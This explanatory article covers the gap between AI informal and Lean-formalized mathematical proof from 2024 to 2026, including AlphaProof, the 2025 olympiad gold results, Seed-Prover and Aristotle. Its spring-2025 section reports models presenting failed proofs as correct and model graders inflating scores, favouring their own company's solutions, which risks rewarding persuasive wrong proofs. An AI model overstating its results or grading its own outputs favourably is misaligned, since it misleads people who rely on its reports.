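# Lag between informal and formal AI mathematical ability, 2024 to 2026

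## Informal proofs, machine-checked proofs and three ways to measure a lag

A mathematical proof is an argument that shows why a statement must be true. Mathematicians have nearly always written proofs for one another in ordinary language mixed with symbols, and a proof is accepted once competent readers have gone through it and found no gap. Such proofs are informal, however carefully written. Computers made formal proofs practical, which are written in the precise language of a proof assistant, a program that can check every step.

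AI systems now write both informal and machine-checked proofs. Large language models, which are trained to predict text, learned most of their mathematics from prose. Some also write formal proofs, nearly always in a proof assistant called Lean, and the two abilities have improved at different rates. The difference matters to mathematicians deciding which AI-written results to believe. It also matters to AI safety researchers, some of whom hope to check an AI's output with a program instead of trusting the AI, as in the proposal known as guaranteed safe AI.

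### One theorem, proved twice

Take the claim that the sum of two even numbers is even. In English, two sentences prove it:

> If m and n are even, there are integers s and t with m = s + s and n = t + t. Then m + n = (s + t) + (s + t), which is an integer added to itself, so m + n is even.

A Lean version, adapted from a beginner's tutorial by ZIB (2024), the Zuse Institute Berlin, takes a few lines:

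```lean
import Mathlib

theorem even_plus_even (m n : ℤ) (hm : Even m) (hn : Even n) :
    Even (m + n) := by
  obtain ⟨s, hs⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨t, ht⟩ := hn
  use s + t
  rw [hs, ht]
  ring
```

The first line loads Mathlib, Lean's shared library, which defines `Even`. The next two lines state the theorem. They introduce two integers, m and n (ℤ is the symbol for the integers), label the assumptions that m and n are even `hm` and `hn`, and give the claim, `Even (m + n)`, after the last lone colon. `by` marks the start of the proof.

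Each line after that is a tactic, a command that carries out one step of the argument. The first `obtain` uses the assumption that m is even to get an integer s with m = s + s, and labels that equation `hs`. The second `obtain` does the same for n, with t and `ht`. To prove that m + n is even, one has to give an integer that produces m + n when added to itself, and `use s + t` supplies s + t. The equation m + n = (s + t) + (s + t) still has to be proved. The tactic `rw`, short for "rewrite", replaces m with s + s and n with t + t. Then `ring`, which proves equations that follow from the ordinary rules of addition and multiplication, completes the proof by confirming that both sides are the same sum in a different order.

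Both versions use the same idea. Lean adds the bookkeeping in the last two lines, which a reader of English does without noticing. It also requires more care with definitions. Mathlib defines an even number as r + r for some r, but an older definition used 2 × c, according to the library's own notes, reproduced in LeanSearch's *Mathlib.Algebra.Group.Even*. The difference wouldn't matter to a human reader, but the change forced small repairs to existing Lean proofs.

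Longer proofs take more bookkeeping to formalize. Even rigorous prose leaves out large amounts of logical detail that a formal version has to spell out (Asperti, Naibo and Sacerdoti Coen, *Thinking Machines*, 2026). The de Bruijn factor is the ratio of a formal proof's length to the human proof's length. According to a 2026 post on the blog Computational Complexity, this factor is probably very large in theoretical computer science, which is probably why few theorems from that field exist in Lean.

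### What the kernel checks

Leonardo de Moura released Lean in 2013. Its core is the kernel, a small program that decides whether a proof follows the rules of Lean's logic. Lean runs the tactics above to build a proof term, a long expression in a minimal internal language, and the kernel checks this term rather than the tactics. According to the guide *Type Checking in Lean 4*, the decisive test for a theorem is whether what the proof term proves matches the theorem as stated. A compiler does a similar check when it confirms that a program returns the kind of value its author declared.

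Because of this design, nobody has to trust the author of a formal proof. The `ring` tactic is complicated software and may well contain mistakes, but a mistake in it can only produce a term that the kernel rejects. The same is true of mistakes by whoever wrote the proof, whether a person or a language model. *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI* (De Moura, 2026) gives the example of a purported proof that 3 is odd because 3 = 2 × 2 + 1. Lean rejects this proof because 2 × 2 + 1 is 5, even though the theorem is true, so a rejection doesn't show that a theorem is false. The kernel itself could also be wrong, but it is small enough that outsiders can write their own checkers and run the same proof through several of them, which partly addresses that doubt.

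Informal mathematics has no equivalent of machine checking. Mathematicians can't personally verify every result their work depends on, so they rely on people they know and journals they trust. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls this the "trust bottleneck".

Lean accepts a file with an unfinished proof, though it gives a warning, if the writer puts `sorry` where the proof should go. This lets people lay out a theorem before proving it. In a discussion in the Lean Zulip Chat Archive (2024), the Lean developer Kyle Miller explained that `sorry` invokes an axiom from which anything follows, and that it marks an unfinished proof only by convention. A theorem that relies on a lemma containing `sorry` is also unproved, even if its own text looks complete and Lean's editor shows the usual check marks beside it. To detect this, a user can ask Lean to list every axiom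 the theorem depends on. Three standard axioms are harmless, but `sorryAx` means that part of the proof is missing.

Large projects openly use `sorry` to mark proofs that are still missing. A team first writes a blueprint that splits the theorem into lemmas and records which lemmas depend on which. The team then states each lemma in Lean with a `sorry` and replaces the `sorry`s with proofs in any order.

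Lean proofs can build on Mathlib, a library whose additions are audited by human experts. *Introduction to Mathlib* (Rothgang, 2026) counts 285,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions from 770 contributors as of August 2026. Mathlib already includes the theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even, so the five-line proof above shrinks to `hm.add hn`, a call to that theorem. When Mathlib lacks a field's basic objects, a formal prover must first define them, while an informal prover can refer to them by name. A model's score in Lean therefore depends on what Mathlib contains as well as on the model's ability.

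### Who writes the statement

Somebody has to write the theorem's formal statement, and the kernel doesn't check that it matches the intended theorem. If the statement above had mistakenly ended in `Even (m + m)`, the kernel would still have accepted a proof of that trivial theorem. Even a correct translation involves choices. For example, the English sentence about "two even numbers" leaves open whether the numbers can be negative, while the formal statement uses ℤ, which includes negative numbers.

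*Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, treats whether a proof is valid and what its statement means as separate questions. It groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with possibly malicious ones. For high-risk cases, it recommends that a trusted party write the statement and a separate tool check that the submitted proof establishes exactly that statement.

In autoformalization, an AI translates informal mathematics into formal language. The kernel can check a translated proof, but it can check only whether a translated statement is well formed. A person must decide whether the statement matches the original problem, a property called statement fidelity. For that reason, the survey *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) calls autoformalization a specification task and "not merely a change of notation". At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad,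 a contest for school students on which developers often test their systems, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof worked from statements that human experts had translated.

### Grading, and learning from the grade

Human markers at the olympiad give each of six solutions up to seven points, so an incomplete argument can earn partial credit. Research mathematics relies on referees, who may be unable to check a long proof fully. Tom Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres, combined hundreds of pages of reasoning with extensive computation. The Indian Express reports that referees at the *Annals of Mathematics* spent years on it and could not certify all of it. Hales then turned to proof assistants, in a project that took about 20 work-years and produced some 500,000 lines.

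Human markers are slow and expensive, so AI developers often have a language model grade informal proofs against a marking scheme. The model can miss the same errors that the prover made. Jiang and colleagues argue that scores and critiques from a trained model are weaker evidence than a proof assistant's check. Other informal tests compare only the final answer with a known one, so a bad argument passes if it reaches the right answer. High scores on these tests are therefore weaker evidence of proving ability than they appear.

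A formal proof either passes or fails, so a proof missing one step out of two hundred gets the same score as a blank page.

That clear verdict makes repeated attempts more useful. Researchers often report pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts succeeds. If every attempt had an independent chance p of success, pass@k would equal 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p at 10 per cent, eight attempts would solve about 57 per cent of the problems and 64 attempts nearly all of them. In practice, a given model has no chance of solving some problems however often it tries, but the number of attempts can still change a score considerably. On miniF2F, a widely used set of competition and course problems in formal languages, Jiang and colleagues list one prover at 26.5 per cent with a single attempt per problem and another at 41.0 per cent with 64. Because the number of attempts differs,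 these scores alone don't show which prover is better.

Extra attempts at a Lean proof take only computing time, because the kernel picks out the one that worked. If a system writes 64 proofs in English, of which one is sound and 63 are wrong but plausible, a reader still has to find the sound one, so the system has not saved them much work.

The proof assistant's verdict also serves as a training signal. In reinforcement learning, a model makes an attempt and receives a reward, and training makes well-rewarded behaviour more likely. For informal text, the reward often comes from another model that has learned to predict which answer people prefer. For formal proofs, Asperti and colleagues list two signals: whether the proof succeeded and whether the tactic was valid. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, a Chinese model trained to write Lean, learned from rewards based on the proof assistant's outcomes.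 Other developers train the next version of a model on the proofs that passed, then repeat. Human markers could not grade proofs at that volume, and a wrong proof gets no reward, however persuasive it is.

Rewarding a model only when the kernel accepts its proof has two weaknesses. First, near misses earn nothing, so a model may go a long time without any reward on hard problems. Some researchers therefore reward each valid tactic up to the first failure. Second, if a bad translation into formal language has changed the problem, the model is rewarded for proving the wrong statement.

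### Three measures of the lag

People who say that formal ability "lags" informal ability may have any of three quantities in mind.

The time lag is the interval between the first informal and the first formal AI system to reach the same result. If one company's system earns full marks at a contest in March with proofs in English, and another company's system does so in September with proofs in Lean, the time lag is six months. If the Lean system had come first, the lag would be negative. This measure compares the best systems anywhere, regardless of cost, and it is reliable only if the two results are correctly judged to be the same. For example, if people translated the problems by hand for the Lean system, it had help that the English system did not need.

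The score gap is the difference between a single model's success rates in natural language and in Lean on the same problems. A model that proves 160 of 200 problems in English (80 per cent) and 60 in Lean (30 per cent) has a score gap of 50 percentage points. The comparison is fair only if the model gets the same number of attempts in both languages. Eight attempts in Lean against one in English would shrink the gap even if the model were no better at Lean.

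The formalization delay is the time between an informal proof of a given theorem and a machine-checked one, whoever wrote either. If a mathematician publishes a proof in January 2020 and a Lean version appears in July 2026, the delay is six and a half years. Delays have varied widely, and difficulty alone explains little of the variation. The four colour theorem had a published proof in 1976 and a formal one in 2005. In 2023 Terence Tao and collaborators formalized a new proof of Marton's conjecture, a problem in additive combinatorics, in three weeks, before they had submitted the paper. That formalization was fast because people wanted it done and the existing formal library could support it.

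The three measures can give different answers and all be correct. If two companies announce perfect scores at the same contest in the same week, one in English and one in Lean, the time lag is zero. That same week, a student could give an ordinary chat model the 200 problems above and find the 50-point gap between its English and Lean scores. The results differ because the Lean company spent a year training its prover on the proof checker's feedback and ran thousands of attempts per problem, whereas the chat model has read far more English mathematics than Lean and gets one try. A 400-page proof from 2015 could still have no formal version because Mathlib lacks the definitions on its first page, which would make its formalization delay eleven years and growing.

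### Two simple answers

There is a decent argument, independent of any benchmark, that AI's informal mathematical ability always runs ahead of its formal ability. A formal proof needs the same idea as an informal one plus much more detail, and models have far less Lean than prose to learn from. In a January 2026 review, Asperti and colleagues found progress in formalized mathematics "significantly more challenging" and judged autoformalization still far from solved.

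The opposite answer is that the lead has vanished. Its supporters can point to the kernel's ability to grade any number of proofs reliably and sift thousands of attempts without human effort. "Autoformalization has become a practical reality in 2026," Hales wrote that October, and Computational Complexity says that nobody needs to write Lean code by hand any more.

The first answer is a universal claim, so it would be false if Lean systems were first on even one kind of task. The second would be false if models in ordinary use still do much worse in Lean than in English, or if the informal lead persists in whole fields that Mathlib barely covers. The review and Hales's remark are almost nine months apart, and the field changes quickly enough that they could both have been right when written.

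## To July 2024: AlphaProof earns a silver-level score with formal proofs

On 25 July 2024, Google DeepMind announced that two of its systems had together solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. The main one, AlphaProof, wrote its proofs in the formal language Lean. No AI system had previously reached medal standard at the contest, in either formal or natural language, so the earliest major result in the record contradicts the claim that informal ability always leads.

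### Why builders chose formal proof

By 2024, language models had been trained on an enormous amount of mathematics, but their proofs were unreliable. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), natural-language systems can produce plausible but wrong intermediate steps, even though they have orders of magnitude more training data than formal systems.

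Reinforcement learning did not fix this, because developers were limited in what they could practically reward. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities*, written just before the 2025 contest, explains that the training relied heavily on problems with short answers. A model lost no reward for a gap in its argument if the answer was right, whereas olympiad markers give at most one point out of seven for a correct answer without a proof.

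Lean's checker made it possible to reward whole proofs, but people had written very little Lean for a model to learn from.

Geometry offered an early way round the shortage. AlphaGeometry, an earlier Google DeepMind system, learned from computer-generated problems. Scientific American's *AI Does Math as Well as Math Olympians* reports that it outperformed most human contestants on a set of 30 olympiad geometry problems, of which the humans solved 15.2 on average and gold medallists 25.9. In one proof it did not use one of the given facts, and so proved a more general theorem than the one in the question. But school geometry has a small set of objects (points, lines, angles and circles) with standard relations between them. Algebra, number theory and combinatorics (the study of counting and arrangement) are much less confined.

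### From a million problems to 80 million statements

Because little mathematics was written in Lean, AlphaProof's builders further trained Gemini, Google's general-purpose language model, to translate ordinary problem statements into Lean. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), about one million problems, from middle-school exercises to olympiad questions, became about 80 million Lean statements, an average of 80 per problem. The translations didn't include proofs, so AlphaProof had to find them itself.

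A separate network wrote the proofs. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature* sixteen months after the contest, describes the full method. The network had three billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and was small compared with the chat models of the time. It first trained on 300 billion tokens (fragments of words and symbols), then on 300,000 examples from Mathlib, each pairing a proof state with the tactic a human had used there. A proof state, which Lean displays midway through a proof, lists the facts known so far and the goal still to prove.

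The proof that two even numbers have an even sum shows what the network had to do. After the line `use s + t`, the known facts are m = s + s and n = t + t, and the goal is m + n = (s + t) + (s + t). The network then proposes tactics. `rw [hs, ht]` is a good proposal because it substitutes the known facts into the goal. `ring` would fail at this point because it doesn't use those facts. One step earlier, the network might have proposed `use s`. Lean accepts this, but it leaves the goal m + n = s + s, which is false in general, so every attempt from there would fail.

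Choosing among such proposals is a search problem, so the team adapted AlphaZero, the algorithm Google DeepMind had earlier used to master chess, shogi and Go. In chess, AlphaZero's network suggests promising moves and estimates how good a position is, and a search explores the most promising lines several moves ahead. In AlphaProof, tactics replace moves and proof states replace positions, and the system wins when Lean accepts the finished proof. There is no opponent, but some tactics split a goal into several smaller ones, all of which the system must prove.

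According to the supplement by Hubert and colleagues, the search samples six tactics at a time. A training problem starts with a budget of 250 simulated lines of play. Each failure raises the budget by 17 per cent, so it would reach its cap of 16,000 after 27 failures.

When a search succeeded, the successful steps became new training examples. Training on them improved the network, which could then prove harder statements and train on those proofs too. A tenth of the training data came from Mathlib, and the system generated the rest. Eric Wieser, one of the developers, confirmed on the Lean community's forum (Wieser (2024), in *IMO results from Google DeepMind*) that the search ran in formal language, so AlphaProof did not write an English proof and then translate it.

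### Why mistranslated statements still helped

Translation errors in the training data mattered much less than one might expect, even though a language model that produces 80 million translations will get many of them wrong, and a bad translation can reward a prover for proving the wrong statement.

A mistranslated problem could still help train AlphaProof. Suppose the English problem asks for a proof that every whole number greater than 1 has a prime factor, and the translator drops "greater than 1". The resulting Lean statement is false, because 1 has no prime factor, but the kernel can check a disproof of it as reliably as a proof of the original. AlphaProof spent half of its training attempts trying to disprove the statement it was given, so it could refute this one by pointing to 1 and learn something true about handling counterexamples in Lean. According to Lemmata's blog post *AlphaProof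 and the IMO*, which draws on a talk by Thomas Hubert, who led the project's development, the team just needed a lot of problems stated in Lean.

The statements still had to be worth attempting. Lemmata suggests that randomly generated Lean statements would mostly be trivial, and notes that training problems should resemble the test problems. Translating real problems gives roughly the right mixture even when individual translations are wrong. Hubert and colleagues also set the training system to give a statement the prover had already mastered a thousandth of the weight of an "interesting" one when choosing what to try next, and to give a disproved statement no weight.

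This tolerance does not extend to an exam, where a contestant who proves a slightly different theorem gets no marks for it. Google DeepMind therefore had people write the Lean statements for the olympiad problems.

### Training during the contest

AlphaProof could also keep learning after it was given a problem. For the hardest problems, it generated variations on the target, tried to prove or disprove them, and trained on its successes until it solved the original. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* calls this test-time reinforcement learning and describes it as the same training loop, with the target and its variants in place of the 80 million general problems. Hubert and colleagues report that it generated millions of variants.

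Similarly, a person who can't prove a claim for all pairs of numbers may try it with one of the numbers fixed at 1, and the easier case may suggest an idea for the general one. AlphaProof's version changes the network, so the system that solves a problem is specialized for that problem. Changing the network this way also takes a lot of computation, which is one reason AlphaProof needed days for the contest.

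### The 2024 olympiad

Students at the olympiad face six problems in two sessions of four and a half hours each. AlphaProof solved Problems 1 and 6, in algebra, and Problem 2, in number theory. AlphaGeometry 2 solved Problem 4, the geometry problem. Neither system solved Problem 3 or Problem 5, both in combinatorics.

Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medal winner, and Joseph Myers, who chaired the committee that selected the problems, scored the solutions under the contest's rules. Each of the four solutions earned the full seven points, for a total of 28 out of 42. That was the top silver score, one point below the gold threshold, which 58 of the 609 contestants reached. Lean proofs accounted for 21 of the 28 points.

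Unlike AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry 2 worked in its own geometry language instead of Lean. A symbolic engine deduced everything it could from the diagram. If that didn't produce a proof, a language model suggested a point or line to add, and the engine tried again. The system solved Problem 4 in 19 seconds by adding a point E that made a right angle, which produced the similar triangles the proof needed. Before the contest, it could solve 83 per cent of the olympiad geometry problems of the previous 25 years, compared with 53 per cent for the first AlphaGeometry.

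#### Finding the answers

Problems 1, 2 and 6 asked contestants to find an answer and prove it correct. When the Lean proofs came out, Heather Macbeth, a mathematician on the forum, asked whether the team had supplied the answers. Wieser confirmed that the team had left a blank for the system to fill. According to Lemmata, Gemini proposed about a hundred candidate answers per problem, and AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each one.

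Problem 1, for example, asks for every real number α such that, for every positive integer n, the sum ⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊nα⌋ is a multiple of n, where ⌊x⌋ means x rounded down to a whole number. "All integers" is a natural guess, but it fails for α = 1 and n = 2, where the sum is 1 + 2 = 3, which is not a multiple of 2. Every even integer does work, because if α = 2k, the sum is 2k(1 + 2 + … + n) = kn(n + 1), which is always a multiple of n. The prover then has to show that no other number works, which is the harder half.

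#### One trick and one long grind

Problem 2 asks for which pairs of positive integers a and b the greatest common divisor of aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a is constant for all large enough n. The only such pair is a = b = 1, and the proof depends on considering ab + 1. Multiplying aⁿ + b by a gives aⁿ⁺¹ + ab. On division by ab + 1, the term ab leaves a remainder of −1, and by Euler's theorem aⁿ⁺¹ leaves a remainder of 1 for infinitely many n. For those n, ab + 1 divides the product, and because it shares no factor with a, it divides aⁿ + b. The same exponents work for bⁿ + a, so ab + 1 divides the common divisor for infinitely many n, and therefore for every n once the divisor is constant. For some such large n, aⁿ leaves a remainder of 1, so ab + 1 must divide 1 + b. This is possible only if a = 1, and by symmetry b = 1.

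AlphaProof found this argument, which Lemmata judged close to the nicest of the official solutions, but its Lean code was less elegant. Floris van Doorn, a mathematician and Lean expert, noticed on the forum that the proof begins with an induction on the number 12, written as 10 + 2, proves everything of substance in the base case, and ends with a trivial induction step. The kernel accepts any valid step, even a pointless one, and AlphaProof's proofs only had to pass the kernel. Human Lean experts wrote the explanatory comments in the published proofs.

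Problem 6, which only five contestants solved, concerns functions f from the rational numbers to the rational numbers. For every x and y, at least one of the equations f(x + f(y)) = f(x) + y and f(f(x) + y) = x + f(y) must hold. The problem asks for the largest number of different values that f(r) + f(−r) can take, and the answer is 2. A human solver would normally establish general facts about f, such as that it never takes the same value twice, and build on them. AlphaProof instead applied the two equations repeatedly and worked through the many resulting cases. Epoch AI found that its proof resembled none of the seven solutions in the organizers' guide. The proof was certainly correct, but Epoch AI's author suspected that this sort of grinding would be a dead end for most interesting mathematics.

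#### What the score leaves out

AlphaProof took up to three days on its problems. Scientific American reported that some took more than 60 hours, while the students had nine hours for the entire contest. Gowers wrote that human competitors with that much time per problem would undoubtedly have scored higher, and Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, asked on the forum whether anyone could claim a silver medal on those terms. The extra time weakens the claim that AlphaProof matched the students. It matters less to whether formal or informal systems were ahead, since no informal system had publicly solved these problems in any amount of time.

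The human translation of the problems matters more, because one of them took considerable work to translate. Problem 5 asks for the fewest attempts a snail needs to be sure of crossing a grid that contains hidden monsters. English readers understand the word "strategy" without a definition, but in Lean someone has to define it as a function that takes everything the snail has learned so far and returns its next path, then define what it means for that function to guarantee success. According to Lemmata, Google DeepMind's experts took more than a day to write the statement, and AlphaProof then made no progress on it. On Problem 3, the team saw signs that the system might earn one point of partial credit and let it run for an extra day, but it did not earn the point.

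### Informal proof in mid-2024

Google DeepMind also tried a natural-language system on the same six problems. It was built on Gemini and needed no translation into Lean. The July 2024 announcement says its results "showed great promise", but gives no score or solutions. The acknowledgements thank eleven people who helped evaluate the system's quality, which hints at how much work it takes to judge informal proofs. A low score is the obvious explanation for the omission, though the company may have had other reasons. Without the score, nobody can say how large the formal system's lead was.

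Other evidence suggests it was substantial. At the press briefing, Google DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli said that no AI system had ever achieved a high success rate on problems of this kind, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind AI becoming a math whiz* (2024). He had an interest in saying so, but tests by outsiders nearly a year later support him. In tests reported by Lemmata, the leading general-purpose models of 2025 could at best solve the easiest of the 2024 problems informally. OpenAI's o4-mini-high and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro failed Problem 2 in about a dozen attempts, although o4-mini-high produced a valid proof after a hint to consider ab + 1. Giving models the correct answer to the snail problem did not help, nor did allowing a hundred attempts in Epoch AI's test.

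Those trials were small and informal, but a larger one supported the same conclusion. MathArena, a project that tests models on recent competitions, had people grade four attempts per model at each problem of the 2025 United States olympiad, which has the same format as the international one. The models could solve two of the six problems, the easiest from each day. Models available in July 2024 were even weaker, so probably none of them could have matched AlphaProof's three solutions.

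More attempts would have done little for the informal models, because there was no good way to pick out the correct proofs. Lemmata made this point while excusing AlphaProof's slowness, noting that if its author had sampled a general model a thousand times, he would have had no good way to tell whether all of the proofs were junk or only 99.9 per cent of them. AlphaProof could keep trying for three days because a computer could check each formal proof.

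Formal AI led informal AI by about a year on this contest, because the first publicly announced informal results at silver level or above were the gold-level scores of July 2025. No one can calculate a score gap for 2024, because AlphaProof wrote only Lean and Google DeepMind published no marks for its Gemini system.

### What the 2025 paper added

In their *Nature* paper of November 2025, Hubert and colleagues describe the method in detail and test AlphaProof on many more problems than the six from the 2024 olympiad. Among other things, they report how its success varied with subject and computing power on formal-imo, a set of past olympiad problems stated in Lean. They measure computing power in TPU-days, where a TPU is Google's own AI chip, so 500 TPU-days could mean 500 chips running for a day.

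| Computing power per problem | Algebra | Number theory | Combinatorics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes, search only | 44.8% | 38.6% | 11.2% |
| 12 TPU-hours, search only | 53.1% | 61.3% | 13.5% |
| 50 TPU-days, with test-time training | 67.9% | 70.3% | 17.6% |
| 500 TPU-days, with test-time training | 72.6% | 75.7% | 20.3% |

Computing power rises 360,000-fold from the top row to the bottom. The success rate nearly doubles in number theory and rises by 28 percentage points in algebra, but by only nine in combinatorics. The two combinatorics failures of 2024 therefore reflect a general weakness, not just that year's problems. The table does not isolate the effect of test-time training, because the rows that use it also use at least a hundred times more computing power than the rows that don't.

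Scientific American suggested that AlphaProof failed in combinatorics because such problems are hard to translate. That can't be the whole explanation, since someone had already translated every problem in formal-imo. A clumsy formal statement may still be hard to reason about, which would be a disadvantage of working in Lean. Epoch AI preferred the explanation that combinatorics problems depend less on standard methods and more on inventing something. That fits better with the 2025 chat models, which failed on the snail problem even though they were working in plain English.

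The paper's abstract says that the olympiad score required "multi-day computation". According to the journal's press release, Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the researchers also noted limitations in solving "other forms of difficult problems" and left these to future research. Outside experts were more specific in Science Media Centre Spain's *An AI system could win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad* (2025). Ramón López de Mántaras, a pioneer of AI research in Spain, listed the cost of training, the days of computing per problem and the human expertise needed to state problems in Lean. He also thought that advanced research, which involves inventing new concepts, was out of reach even in the medium term.

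Lean users had argued about that last point on the day of the original announcement. Buzzard called olympiad problems child's play next to research, because a short list of techniques solves them all, and said that Lean still lacked the definitions needed even to state the interesting conjectures in his field. Kim Morrison, a Mathlib maintainer, thought research use was much closer. Morrison argued that mathematicians working on a large problem often need to know whether some small intermediate claim is true, and that even a bare "yes" from a prover they could not understand would be valuable. By 2026 a system called AlphaProof Nexus was proving research theorems.

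## July 2025: Gold-level olympiad results in natural language and in Lean

In the spring of 2025, language models could rarely write a complete olympiad proof in English. In July, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind earned gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad by solving five problems with English proofs. Two other companies solved the same five problems with formal proofs only days later, before the end of the month.

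### Low scores in the spring

*Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) describes MathArena's grading of the 2025 United States olympiad, which gives the clearest evidence of how well models could write informal proofs at the time. The team ran each of 11 models four times on each of the six problems, starting within hours of the problems' release. Four strong former competitors shared the marking, and two of them read each solution. The United States olympiad publishes no marking schemes, so the team wrote its own and awarded up to seven points per problem.

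A May update of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had the best average, 12.6 points out of 42. Seven of the 11 models averaged 2 points or fewer, and only one of their 168 solutions earned full marks. Three of the four best models came out after the problems were public, so their training data may have included the problems. The exception, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 10.3.

Leading models did about as well as top human competitors in contests that required only a numerical answer. Petrov and colleagues trace some of the failures on proofs to training that rewards a marked final answer. Problem 5 requires finding every positive integer k that makes a certain expression a whole number. A model called QwQ correctly found that all even numbers qualify, but gave 2 as its final answer. Other models generalized from a pattern in a few small cases without proving that it always held. Human contestants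 usually know when they have failed to solve a problem, but the models almost always presented their solutions as correct.

Other models could not reliably mark the proofs either. The team gave three models the marking scheme and a correct solution and asked them to grade. OpenAI's o3-mini gave its own solutions an average of 19.5 points, while the human judges gave them 0.9. A newer model, o4-mini, came closer to the human marks but gave 41.3 per cent more points to solutions from OpenAI's models. A developer who used such marks as a training reward would have taught a model to write bad but persuasive proofs.

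### Gold-level proofs in English

OpenAI announced its result on 19 July, right after the olympiad's closing ceremony, while Google DeepMind waited until 21 July, according to the post *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*. Each company's system solved Problems 1 to 5 and scored 35 out of 42, the minimum for gold. Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025) reports that only 26 of the 630 students scored higher. Both systems read the official problems in English and worked within the students' time limit of four and a half hours per session. OpenAI's model had no internet access and no mathematical software.

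The olympiad's coordinators marked Google's solutions by the criteria they used for students. Gregor Dolinar, the olympiad's president, said that the graders found them "clear, precise and most of them easy to follow". The organizers confirmed that the solutions were complete and correct but did not examine the system that produced them. Three former olympiad medallists, not the official coordinators, graded OpenAI's proofs. The company posted the proofs online, some of them five to ten pages long.

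Google disclosed a little about its method. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) describes "parallel thinking", in which the model explores several possible solutions at once and combines them before answering. Google also trained this version of Gemini by reinforcement learning on theorem-proving and other multi-step problems. It gave the model a collection of high-quality solutions to other problems and general hints on approaching olympiad questions.

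OpenAI's three-person team began work a few months before the contest and used a general-purpose reasoning model. Alexander Wei, one of the three, credited general-purpose reinforcement learning and longer computation when answering, in a statement reproduced by the blogger Simon Willison. His colleague Sheryl Hsu told Scientific American that the team had increased the model's thinking time per problem from minutes to hours, with "surprising gains".

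Luong and Lockhart do not say how Google scored proofs during training, and Wei and Hsu did not say in their interview how OpenAI did. Google calls its approach "based purely on natural language", so a formal checker probably played little part. Hsu listed "being able to grade outputs that aren't single answers" among the advances behind OpenAI's score, which suggests the company had built a much better automatic grader than the ones that failed in the spring.

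Scores also jumped from spring to July partly because people tested different kinds of models. Petrov and colleagues used models that anyone could buy access to, and their top-scoring run cost 91 cents for all 24 attempts. The July models were unreleased and had hours to work on the problems.

Neither system solved Problem 6. OpenAI's model gave no answer, which Wei took as a sign that the model was learning to recognize what it doesn't know. But one problem is weak evidence, and nobody outside OpenAI could test the model.

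### Seed-Prover's pool of lemmas

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, entered a Lean system called Seed-Prover at the organizers' invitation, with a deadline of 18 July. According to a 23 July post by the company's AI research group (ByteDance Seed, 2025), the system fully solved four problems in three days and earned two points for an incomplete solution to Problem 1. The organizers certified a total of 30 points, a silver-medal score. The same post reported that, after further searching, the system had complete proofs of the first five problems.

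AlphaProof had chosen one tactic at a time, but Seed-Prover (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2025) writes an entire Lean proof, beginning with lemmas and ending with a main proof that uses them. Lean can check each lemma separately, so a failed attempt may still produce verified lemmas, which the system stores in a pool for later attempts. In training, the model received a reward of 1 for a proved statement and 0 otherwise. Some training prompts also included English hints, English proofs or earlier failed attempts, so that the model learned to use them.

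The system has three levels of effort:

- **Light.** The model revises each attempt 8 to 16 times, using Lean's error messages and its own summaries of what went wrong. This takes one or two hours. On one problem from the 2022 olympiad, it succeeded with the equivalent of at most 256 attempts, while the model without revision needed 8,192.
- **Medium.** The system gives each difficult lemma its own rounds of revision, then returns to the main proof. Seed-Prover solved Problem 5 of the 2025 contest this way. Proofs at this level can exceed 1,000 lines.
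- **Heavy.** The system starts by guessing. It proposes about 5,000 conjectures about the problem and tries to prove or disprove each one. If the problem concerns an unknown function, for example, one conjecture might be that the function never takes the same value twice. After days of work, the pool holds several thousand proved facts, and the system passes a few hundred of the most promising to a final attempt. Facts that were hard to prove rank highly, because they often turn out to be crucial. Problems 1, 3 and 4 needed this level.

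The heavy setting doesn't require the system to have a complete plan, and Chen and colleagues argue that this lets it solve problems that the model can't solve directly in English. That would be an advantage for formal systems, because a pool of several thousand facts is only useful if almost all of them are true, and a model working in English would have to rely on its own judgement of each one.

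Lean had little support for olympiad geometry, so ByteDance built a separate program, Seed-Geometry. After a person translated Problem 2 into the program's language, Seed-Geometry solved it in two seconds.

### Aristotle's English drafts

Harmonic, a start-up that builds AI for mathematics, announced its own gold-level result on 28 July. Harmonic's *Aristotle Achieves Gold Medal-Level Performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad* emphasizes that nobody had to check the proofs by hand.

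Harmonic's *Aristotle* (2025) describes a system in which a language model writes an informal proof in English, splits it into lemmas that each need only a short argument, and translates the lemma statements into Lean. The model corrects any errors that Lean reports in the translations. A search program then tries to prove the lemmas and the main theorem one tactic at a time, as AlphaProof did. The model that guides this search has more than 200 billion parameters, whereas AlphaProof's network had three billion. If the theorem is still unproved, the system marks which lemmas were proved, and the language model revises the plan. Between rounds, Aristotle can retrain on its own attempts at the problem.

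When a tactic splits a goal into several, Aristotle's search works on the hardest one first, so it wastes little effort on the easy ones if the hardest turns out to be impossible. Like AlphaProof, it can also try to disprove a goal, which lets it rule out false lemmas from a bad translation.

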